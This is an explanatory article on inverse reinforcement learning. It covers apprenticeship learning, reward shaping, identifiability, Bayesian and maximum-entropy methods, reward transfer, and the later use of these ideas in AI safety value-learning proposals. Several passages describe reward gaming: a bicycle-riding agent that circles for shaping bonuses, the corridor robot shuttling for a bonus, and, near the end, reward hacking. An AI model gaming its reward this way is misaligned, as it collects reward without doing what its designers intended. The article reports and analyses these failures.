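If the expert in the corridor always goes right, then $\mu_E$ = (1, 0.9, 8.1). If the first policy is "always left", its feature expectations are (10, 0, 0), and the weights are the difference, (−9, 0.9, 8.1). The best policy for this reward is "always right", which matches the expert exactly, so the loop stops after one round. If the expert's true reward is (0, 0, 1), the weights are wrong about cell 1, where the penalty is larger than the reward for cell 3. The error is even larger for the previous section's expert, who gets 0.8 in cell 1. If the first policy had instead shuttled between cells 2 and 3, the weights would have been (0, −3.8, 3.8), and the best policy would still have been "always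 right".

The algorithm takes two rounds with a different expert. Suppose the true reward is (0, 2, 1), so the expert shuttles between cells 2 and 3, and the first policy is "always right". The initial distance to the expert is 5.4.

| Round | Weights for cells 1, 2, 3 | Best policy for these weights | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 3.8, −3.8 | shuttle between cells 1 and 2 | 2.9 |
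| 2 | −2.0, 2.1, −0.1 | shuttle between cells 2 and 3 | 0 |

The expert visits cell 2 more often than "always right" does and cell 3 less often, so the first weights favour cell 2 and penalise cell 3. The planner then avoids cell 3 completely. If we stopped there, after recovering a reward once and planning for it once, the robot would earn 9.5 under the expert's reward, slightly less than the 9.9 that "always right" earns and far below the expert's 13.7. The second round corrects the mistake by penalising cell 1. The weight on cell 3 is still slightly negative, although the expert gets a reward of 1 there.

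"Recover a reward, then plan" therefore simplifies the algorithm, which uses each plan to find what is wrong with the current reward weights and to choose the next ones.

### The weights as a direction

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues found in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) that the projection method is, with a slight modification, an optimisation method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. The feature expectations of all possible mixtures form a solid shape with flat sides, and each corner belongs to a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. In the corridor, the corners are the four rows of the table of behaviours. Apprenticeship learning looks for the point of this shape closest to the expert's feature expectations.

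Listing the corners is impractical in a larger problem, because the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. The Frank–Wolfe method only has to find the corner furthest in a given direction, and planning for a reward finds it. The vector $w$ runs from the current mixture to the expert. It gets shorter as the mixture improves, and it would only by coincidence point the same way as the expert's true weights.

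Zahavy and colleagues used the connection to speed up the algorithm. Their version also takes "away steps", which remove weight from bad policies that entered the mixture early. The number of rounds needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ then grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In the original analysis, it grows slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon^2$, so ten times the precision requires over a hundred times as many rounds.

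### Which policy does the learner follow?

When the loop stops, it has produced a list of policies, at least one of which earns within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under the true reward. The algorithm doesn't identify which one, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer test the policies and pick one that performs acceptably. With a small extension to the method, the designer has to examine at most $k + 1$ policies, or 16 if there are 15 features. A designer who doesn't want to choose can use a quadratic program to find the mixture of policies closest to $\mu_E$ and have the learner follow it.

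The two options can give different results. Suppose an expert tosses a coin at the start of each run to decide whether to stay in cell 1 or go to cell 3. The expert's feature expectations are (5.5, 0.45, 4.05). Starting from "always left", the projection method computes the weights (−4.5, 0.45, 4.05), plans, and finds "always right". An even mixture of the two policies matches the expert exactly.

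If the expert's reward is 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, the expert and the mixture both earn 4.05. "Always right" earns 8.1, and a designer who watched both policies would presumably choose it. But if the expert's reward is 1 in cell 1, the expert and the mixture both earn 5.5, and "always right" earns only 1. The mixture earns as much as the expert under either reward because it copies the expert's coin toss, but the policy produced by planning for the computed reward is not guaranteed to do so.

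Christiano concludes on Arbital that the method imitates the expert, even though it uses reinforcement learning. The mixture never does better than the expert, and it reproduces every quirk that the features can measure. A person who picks a policy from the list can sometimes do better, but that improvement comes from the person's judgement.

### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem limits the number of rounds. Both versions of the algorithm stop after at most

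$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof relies on the planner being exact. The expert's feature expectations lie some distance away in the direction $w$, and the best policy for $w$ lies at least as far in that direction. Moving towards this policy therefore always brings the mixture closer to the expert. As long as the distance is above $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k}/\sqrt{k + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$, which is below 1.

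With 15 features and $\varepsilon(1-\gamma) = 0.1$, this factor is about 0.9997, and the proof limits the number of rounds to roughly 11,000. No policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so choosing 0.1 means accepting a loss of up to a tenth of that maximum, or 1 out of 10 in the corridor.

The second theorem deals with the fact that the learner has to estimate $\mu_E$ from recordings. Let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance of failure. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the algorithm stops within the same order of rounds and its policy earns at least as much as the expert minus $\varepsilon$, provided that the number of recorded trajectories $m$ satisfies

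$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For each feature, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average over the recorded trajectories is far from the true value. Adding up these limits for all $k$ features gives the formula. For 15 features, $\varepsilon(1-\gamma) = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $3{,}000 \times \ln 600$, or about 19,000 trajectories.

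The number of states doesn't appear in either formula, so a huge environment needs no more demonstrations than a small one with the same number of features. This advantage disappears if the designer doesn't know which features matter and uses one per state. For a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the second formula would then require about 44 million trajectories.

These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, but the learner may need far fewer. In the driving test, Abbeel and Ng had 15 features and used one two-minute recording. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that test, and we can judge the method there only by its results. One long recording probably contains much more information than one trajectory in the formula, since the driver keeps meeting new traffic.

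### A large grid and five ways to drive

The first test used the 128 by 128 grid, where only a few of the 64 square regions carried a reward. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three simple ways of copying the expert. One was the crude cloning program, which moves at random wherever it hasn't seen the expert. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either taking the expert's most common action there or choosing each action as often as the expert did.

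The apprenticeship algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. The two methods with one rule per region never reached that level, because the best action changes within a region. When the algorithm was given in advance the regions that had a reward, it needed even fewer demonstrations. The projection version converged slightly faster than the max-margin version.

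The comparison favours planning because the learner had the exact features from which Abbeel and Ng built the true reward. The learner also had every transition probability, which the copying methods did not use.

The second test was a simulated highway. The learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five of the features record which of these positions the car is in, and ten record the distance to the closest car in its lane. One of the authors demonstrated five styles of driving for two minutes each:

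- **Nice:** avoid collisions above all, and prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road.
- **Nasty:** hit as many cars as possible.
- **Right lane nice:** keep to the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting anyone.
- **Right lane nasty:** drive off the road on the right, and come back to hit cars in the right lane.
- **Middle lane:** stay in the middle and ignore all other cars.

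The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and then a person looked at the policies and selected one. For each selected policy, Abbeel and Ng reported the feature expectations and the weights that produced it. The feature expectations for the five positions add up to 1, so they amount to shares of driving time.

| Style | Collisions (teacher / learner) | Right lane (teacher / learner) | Weight on collisions |
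|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.60 / 0.60 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.47 / 0.58 | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.71 / 0.74 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.29 / 0.27 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.00 / 0.00 | +0.009 |

Judged by eye, the learner reproduced all five driving styles. Nobody had written down a true reward for any of them, so its performance could not be scored against one. The match is loosest for the nasty driver, where the learner had more collisions than the driver it copied. The positive weight on collisions in that row is what we would expect for someone who tries to hit other cars, and nothing in the method rules it out.

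Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but stress that their theory guarantees nothing about them. In two of the driving styles, the learner drove as intended even though some weights did not match the preferences demonstrated. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the weights for these lanes are almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The middle-lane driver spent no time in either of the other lanes and so showed no preference between them, yet the weights are −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right.

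In the test, the designer did not have to adjust 15 weights by hand, but still had to recognise good driving, or bad driving when that was the goal, among a set of candidates.

### Doing better than the expert

In 2007, Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the 2004 guarantee keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's, so an apprentice that learns from a poor expert will also perform poorly.

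They turned the problem into a game between two players. One player chooses a policy for the apprentice. The other chooses the weights, and tries to make the apprentice look as bad as possible compared with the expert:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \left[ w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \right]$$

Here $\psi$ is a mixture of policies. The feature weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, so the designer must know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. Each feature must be defined so that more of it is better, as with "no collision".

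The value of the game, $v^*$, is never negative. By a theorem of John von Neumann, the value is the same whichever player moves first, so we can suppose the weights are chosen first. The apprentice can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert. If some mixture beats the expert on every feature, $v^*$ is positive, and the apprentice will do better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

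The algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it plans for the current weights and compares the result with the expert. It then lowers the weight of a feature more if the apprentice did well on it, so the features on which the apprentice lags count for more in the next round. At the end it mixes all the policies in equal parts. The number of rounds it needs grows with $\ln k$ instead of $k \ln k$. Syed and Schapire's formula for the number of demonstrations also lacks the factor $k$ in front. For the 15-feature example, it gives about 11,500 trajectories if all other errors are negligible. Syed and Schapire believe this part of the analysis also applies to the projection method.

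They compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions, and staying on the road. A "fast" expert drove at top speed without caring about collisions, and a "bad" expert drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
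| Game method, fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the apprentice drove the same after watching the bad expert as it did with no demonstrations, so its good driving came from the designer's decision about which features are good. The fast expert's demonstrations did affect the apprentice, which kept the expert's speed and halved the collisions.

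A designer who is unsure about a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert. So the improvement depends on knowing something about the reward that the demonstrations don't reveal. It also requires overruling an expert who disagrees with the designer's chosen signs. Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver wanted to hit cars, but a designer who had given collisions a negative sign would have treated this as bad driving.

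### On real robots

Several teams used these ideas on hardware, usually after changing them. In their 2007 paper *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng taught a small four-legged robot called LittleDog to cross rough ground. Even an expert would struggle to specify every footstep across a terrain, so they split the task into two levels. The robot first plans a path for its body, then footsteps along that path, and both levels share one set of reward weights.

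The teacher demonstrated one path and corrected 20 footsteps, which took about 10 minutes. The program took each correction to mean that the suggested foothold has a higher reward than the others within reach. To learn from the path, it alternated between fitting weights and planning, much as the 2004 algorithm did. The robot then crossed the training terrain in 31 seconds, compared with 40 seconds without learning. On a harder terrain that it had not trained on, it took 35 seconds, compared with 46 seconds when it had learned only from the footsteps. It fell over there when it had learned only from the path or not at all. Kolter and colleagues had previously spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, and none of those attempts did significantly better than the learned one. They tested on only one new terrain, but the saving in labour is what Abbeel and Ng had hoped for.

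*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a more recent system that drove a real car in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, with a trained operator ready to take over. With its safety filter off, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. Most of the operator's takeovers happened where the test rules required them, and two were due to undesired behaviour.

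The helicopter experiments at Stanford University followed the 2004 algorithm less closely. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a reward with 24 features, including errors in position and abrupt changes in the controls. They recorded a pilot and ran the algorithm, but flying with the weights from its successive rounds was often unsafe. This may be because early rounds can go badly wrong. In the corridor, the first round sent the robot to the wrong end, and a real helicopter may not survive a mistake like that.

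They therefore chose the weights by hand, "following the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the algorithm. After each attempt they looked for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot and adjusted those weights. For example, their first controller for a flip oscillated, unlike the pilot, so they increased the penalty for sudden changes in the controls. The helicopter became the first to perform four aerobatic manoeuvres autonomously. In one of them, a steeply tilted circle, it stayed within about 1.5 metres of the intended path on average for twelve circuits. Expert pilots can manage this for one or two circuits at most. This success supports the idea of comparing features with an expert, but it is weaker evidence for the algorithm because people chose the weights.

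By 2010 the group had largely stopped looking for the pilot's reward. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre, kept the best five or so, and inferred the path the pilot had been trying to fly. The reward then penalized the helicopter for leaving that path. They could teach a new manoeuvre in less than an hour, and the helicopter flew as well as the pilot or better. A fairly wide range of rewards worked, probably because the inferred path was very close to one the helicopter could actually fly. This kind of reward wouldn't work on a highway, where the traffic changes, but it works for a helicopter doing flips in an empty sky.

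## Can behaviour reveal the reward when the expert acts optimally?

The helicopter team could stop looking for the pilot's reward because the helicopter only had to fly manoeuvres that the pilot had demonstrated. A machine that has to act under new conditions needs to know more about the expert's reward. But even if the expert never makes a mistake, and the observer has unlimited demonstrations and knows every transition probability, many rewards explain the expert's behaviour. Some differences between these rewards never affect what a planner does, and others affect it only when the environment changes.

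### Differences that never matter

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the best policy unchanged, as the gaps in the corridor showed. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of changes that preserve the best policy. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn.

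Shaping can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a program that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. The corridor robot that shuttled back and forth for the bonus in cell 2 had the same problem.

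The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent leaves. Ng and colleagues give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policy stays the same whatever potentials the designer picks. To see why, add up the discounted extras along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

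Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The remaining term at the end of the sum shrinks to zero because $\gamma$ is below 1. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from $s_0$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking stays the same.

With a potential of 2 in cell 2, the corridor robot gains 1.8 when it enters that cell and loses 2 when it leaves, so it no longer gains by shuttling. Adding a constant is the special case where all states have the same potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the problem.

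### Differences that show up later

A reward of (0, 0, 1) explains why the corridor expert always goes right. So does (−1, 0, 0), which penalises cell 1. Its gaps between right and left are 1, 1 and 0, so going right is never worse than going left. Neither reward is a rescaled, shifted or shaped version of the other. Both fit because the demonstrations show only that right is at least as good as left and don't show how much better it is.

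If the robot gains a third action, "stay", a planner with the reward (0, 0, 1) sends it to cell 3, but a planner with (−1, 0, 0) only has to get it out of cell 1 and may leave it in cell 2 forever.

One might blame the zero gap in cell 3 and insist that the expert's policy be strictly best. That doesn't solve the problem, as we can see by letting the reward depend on the action as well as the cell. Take the expert's reward (0, 0, 1) and shape it, using the expert's own values of 8.1, 9 and 10 as potentials. Going left in cell 3 used to lead to cell 2, so its shaped reward is 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9. The full list is:

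| Cell | Reward for "right" | Reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.90 |

"Always right" is the only optimal policy for this reward in the original corridor. But the reward only penalises departures from the expert's policy, and it no longer shows that cell 3 is the goal. If someone rewires the robot so that "right" drives it left, the planner keeps issuing "right" and the robot ends up in cell 1, as it would under a cloned policy.

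This is consistent with the theorem, because shaping is harmless under any transition probabilities as long as the bonus depends on where the robot actually goes. The list instead gives each command a bonus based on the cell it led to under the old wiring, which makes the old transition probabilities part of the reward.

The next table shows what a robot starting in cell 1 would earn under the expert's reward if it planned for each of the three learned rewards. A range means that several policies tie under the learned reward, so the result depends on which one the planner returns.

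| Learned reward | Original corridor | With "stay" added | With the controls swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | 4.3 to 8.1 | 0 to 8.1 | 4.3 to 8.1 |
| Fines for going left | 8.1 | no reward defined for "stay" | 0 |

Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward because they saw it as the most transferable definition of a task. This is true of the expert's own reward, but Step 1 only guarantees a reward that fits the demonstrations, which may transfer no better than a list of actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the related point that ambiguity is a problem for some uses of a reward and harmless for others. For example, the list of fines works for imitating the expert in the original corridor.

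Researchers can easily miss the problem because they usually test a learned reward by planning with it and watching the result in one environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, warn that the same reward may produce very different behaviour in a slightly different environment. They propose a distance between reward functions that bounds how much a planner can lose by using one in place of the other, even under new transition probabilities. Checking a learned reward this way requires the true reward, so the method is mainly useful for testing algorithms on problems where the true reward is known.

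### Keeping all the candidates

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single recovered reward with a probability distribution over rewards. The designer chooses a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before any demonstrations. Each observed action then updates it by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*(s, a, R)}$$

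Here $Q^*(s, a, R)$ is the total discounted reward an agent collects under $R$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. $\alpha$ represents the observer's confidence in the expert. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the formula describes an expert who always takes the best action and picks at random when several are tied.

This makes ties between actions informative. An expert with the reward (−1, 0, 0) would go left half the time in cell 3, so ten moves to the right there make that reward about a thousand times less probable relative to (0, 0, 1). But (0.8, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) both make "always right" the only best policy, so no amount of watching an optimal expert in this corridor will change their relative probability from the prior.

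The inferred reward therefore depends heavily on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero for problems where few states matter, and one that favours very low and very high rewards for problems with a clear goal. They also show that the 2000 algorithm, with its λ penalty, amounts to picking the most probable reward under one such prior, the Laplacian, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified.

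Planning with a distribution over rewards is simple because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Its average value over the candidates therefore equals its value under the mean reward, and Ramachandran and Amir conclude that planning for the mean reward minimises the expected loss. For example, if (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0) are equally likely, the mean is (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and a robot with a "stay" action goes to cell 3, a choice that is optimal under both rewards.

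Averaging is less helpful when the candidate rewards make different actions optimal. Suppose a wall separates cells 2 and 3, the robot starts in cell 2, and the rewards (0.8, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) are equally likely. Their mean is (−0.1, 0, 1), so the robot stays in cell 2. Staying is optimal under the second reward but gives up 7.2 in reward under the first. The mean also doesn't show how far apart the candidates were.

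Computing the distribution is hard as well. Ramachandran and Amir's program moves through the space of rewards in small random steps and updates the optimal policy whenever a step changes it. Gleave and Toyer wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers had only demonstrated Bayesian IRL in fairly simple environments, such as small problems with discrete states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) greatly reduced the computation needed for each sampling step and extended this kind of sampling to continuous state spaces.

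### The least committed prediction

The 2004 algorithm had an ambiguity of its own, since many mixtures of policies can match the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them with a rule from statistics: of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's features, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. It expresses no preference between paths beyond what matching the features requires. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives each path $\zeta$ the probability

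$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}$$

where $f_\zeta$ contains the path's feature totals, $\theta$ the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and the probability rises exponentially with the reward. To fit the weights, the algorithm computes how much of each feature the current model predicts, then raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of and lowers the others. In the deterministic case this search cannot get stuck at a local optimum.

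Ziebart and colleagues applied their model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. They described each road segment by features such as its speed limit and number of lanes. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72 per cent, and a model that scored one action at a time, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, gave 77 per cent. The drivers had many different destinations, and the same feature weights had to explain all the trips, which is harder than explaining a single task.

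The method keeps the 2004 algorithm's guarantee of matching the expert's performance. It selects a single prediction of behaviour but does not prove that $\theta$ is the driver's reward. It also models the expert as taking every path with some nonzero probability, so no finite weights exactly reproduce the behaviour of a driver who never goes left.

Gleave and Toyer describe the later, more general version, maximum causal entropy IRL, which models an expert who maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. When outcomes are uncertain, the bonus must count only the randomness in the expert's choices. Otherwise the model would favour risky actions merely because their results are hard to predict. In this model, a "faultless" expert is optimal for the combined objective, and most theorems about recovering a reward assume such an expert.

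### When two environments are enough

When the expert randomises, the observer learns how much better one action is than another, as well as which is better. If the weight $\tau$ on the randomness bonus is 1 and an expert goes right nine times out of ten and left otherwise, then right must be better than left by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

Even so, Cao and colleagues proved that one environment isn't enough if the reward can depend on both states and actions. For any choice of values $v(s)$, exactly one reward produces both those values and the expert's policy $\pi$:

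$$f(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

In the corridor, such a reward has six entries, one for each cell and action. The policy places three constraints on them, which leaves the three values of $v$ free. The last two terms are shaping with potential $-v$, and they contain the transition probabilities of the environment where the observer watched the expert. Setting $v$ to zero leaves only $\tau \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is the policy rewritten as a reward, like the list of fines for going left.

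A second environment can remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues' identification theorem says that the observer can determine the reward up to an added constant under these conditions:

- The observer sees two experts, or one expert twice, with the same reward, states and actions but different discount factors or transition probabilities.
- Both policies are optimal for the reward plus the randomness bonus, and the observer knows $\tau$ and the probability of every action in every state.
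- The observer knows both discount factors, $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, and both sets of transition probabilities, $P$ and $\tilde P$.
- The two problems are "value-distinguishing". This means that whenever two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy the equation below for every state and action, at least one of them is constant.

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s, a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

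If two rewards both fit, the difference between them must have the form of a shaping term in both environments. Under the last condition, only a constant difference can do this.

The corridor passes this test if the second expert has a different discount factor, or if the second robot has its controls swapped. It fails if the only change is a wall between cells 2 and 3. Setting both functions to (0, 1, 1) then solves the equation, because the wall only affects moves between cells 2 and 3, which both have the value 1. The observer still can't distinguish a real reward for leaving cell 1 from a shaping term.

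Cao and colleagues illustrated the theorem on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Their program first used only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, and it found different rewards from different starting points. These rewards reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. Adding the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 let the program recover the true reward up to a constant, with small numerical errors.

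If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state, a single environment can be enough. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues prove that it is enough exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked directly if both can be reached in one step from the same state, and indirectly through a chain of such links. The corridor's states are all linked, so an expert who sometimes goes left there would reveal whether the reward is (0, 0, 1) or (0.8, 0, 1). The observer infers this from how often the expert takes the worse action, so the answer depends on the expert randomising according to the assumed formula, which people may not do.

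### Choosing what to ask

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a way to recover the reward from an expert who never randomises. The reward is split into a known part that belongs to the task and a part that the person brings to every task, such as staying healthy and obeying the law, which the learner has to find.

If the learner can design the tasks, it can pick a reference state, whose reward counts as zero, and build an environment in which the person either remains in the current state or moves to the reference state for good. If the person remains, the current state's personal and task rewards add up to at least zero. The learner then changes the task reward and observes another demonstration, halving the range of possible personal rewards each time. Each demonstration covers every starting state, so if the personal rewards lie between −1 and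 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. The number of demonstrations needed for a precision of $\varepsilon$ grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

This requires complete freedom to set tasks, which nobody has with a real person's life. If the learner can't choose the tasks, the same one may recur forever, and the learner then never finds the full reward. Amin and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. If the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the learner's loss exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the learner makes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$ such mistakes, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward parameters. The learner can therefore act well in almost all the tasks it meets without ever identifying the reward, but any of its mistakes could be serious.

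### Planning for the whole set

Other researchers accept the ambiguity and work with the feasible set, which contains every reward compatible with the evidence. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces the idea to the 2000 paper, which defined the set implicitly, and credits Metelli and colleagues (2021) with the first analysis of how much data it takes to estimate the set.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods draw an arbitrary reward from this set and then treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set. They also report that loss, so the designer can see whether the evidence is good enough for the intended use.

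In the walled corridor, suppose the feasible set contains just (0.8, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). From cell 2, a robot can spend from 0 to 9 discounted steps in cell 1. Never entering cell 1 loses 7.2 under the first reward, and entering it permanently loses 9 under the second. The cautious choice is to spend 4 discounted steps there, which loses 4 under either reward. This is a better guarantee than planning for the mean gave, but an expert with either reward would behave differently. Without more evidence about cell 1, no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

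### Transfer put to the test

The identification theorem gives a yes or no answer, but in practice a reward can transfer well to one new environment and badly to another. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) treats transferability as a matter of degree. Demonstrations in each environment reveal only some components of the reward, and the learned reward transfers to environments where behaviour depends mostly on those components.

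Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to decide where to watch the expert. Their learner first goes through a fixed list of environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in whichever environment would reveal most about the reward components that are still poorly estimated. They prove that, after the first phase, the worst loss across the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In an environment outside the list, some loss may never go away, because it comes from components that none of the listed environments reveals. The proof assumes an expert who randomises in the way described above, with a known $\tau$, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

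In a test with 100 small mazes, the learner often asked to see the expert in mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which reveals that all reachable cells are equally rewarding. A version of the learner that skipped the first phase performed as well after 20 demonstrations as one that went through the mazes in turn did after 100.

Villin and colleagues also tested the transferability argument on random problems with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations and then tested it in 1,000 new environments. The reward learners planned again in each environment, while the cloned policy stayed the same. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training list.

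| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, environments chosen from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward learning, environments chosen after a first phase | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Reward learning, environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learning, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Learning a reward in one environment and replanning with it did worse than copying the expert's actions. The problems were small and random, the measure counted only the worst case, and the learner had no hand-picked features to narrow down the candidate rewards, so a well-designed driving system might do better. Still, if the argument from transferability is right, reward learning should win this comparison, and it won clearly only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

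## How did the two steps become a plan for learning human values?

In the last of those tests, copying the expert worked better than learning a reward from a single environment. But a machine can't copy an expert at a task that no human can do. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, were thinking about machines more capable than any person, whose designers could neither demonstrate everything the machines should do nor write down all the values they should act on. Between 2011 and 2018, several of these researchers described a machine that learns what people value and then acts on it. Some of them cited IRL as a way to learn those values, though the earliest proposal doesn't seem to have drawn on IRL.

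### Dewey's value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, started from I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that machines more intelligent than people would repeatedly improve themselves. How well human values fared would then depend on those machines' goals. Dewey argued that reinforcement learning was the wrong way to give them goals, because an agent trained this way aims to maximise the reward it receives, which is not what people want from it. *Value Learning*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI risk, mentions reward hacking as one possible result, where the agent collects reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

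Dewey proposed building "value learners" instead, agents that learn and maximise a utility function they don't know at first. A utility function is similar to a reward function, but it can rate a whole history of observations and actions at once. The designers don't need to know the right utility function, as long as they tell the agent what counts as evidence about it.

The agent keeps a probability for each possible utility function $U$. To choose an action $a$, it considers every possible history $h$ and maximises

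$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where $P(h \mid a)$ is the chance that the history comes about if the agent takes the action now, and $P(U \mid h)$ is how probable the utility function would be in the light of that history.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that is delivering a sandwich and assigns a 60 per cent probability to its customer being at work and 40 per cent to the customer being at home. Delivering to the right place is worth 10 and delivering to the wrong place is worth nothing, so flying straight to the office is worth 6 on average and flying to the house is worth 4. If the drone phones first, it can deliver to the right place, but the sandwich gets cold, which reduces the value to 9. A value learner would therefore phone, whereas a machine that settled on the most probable utility function and then planned for it would fly to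 the office and be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

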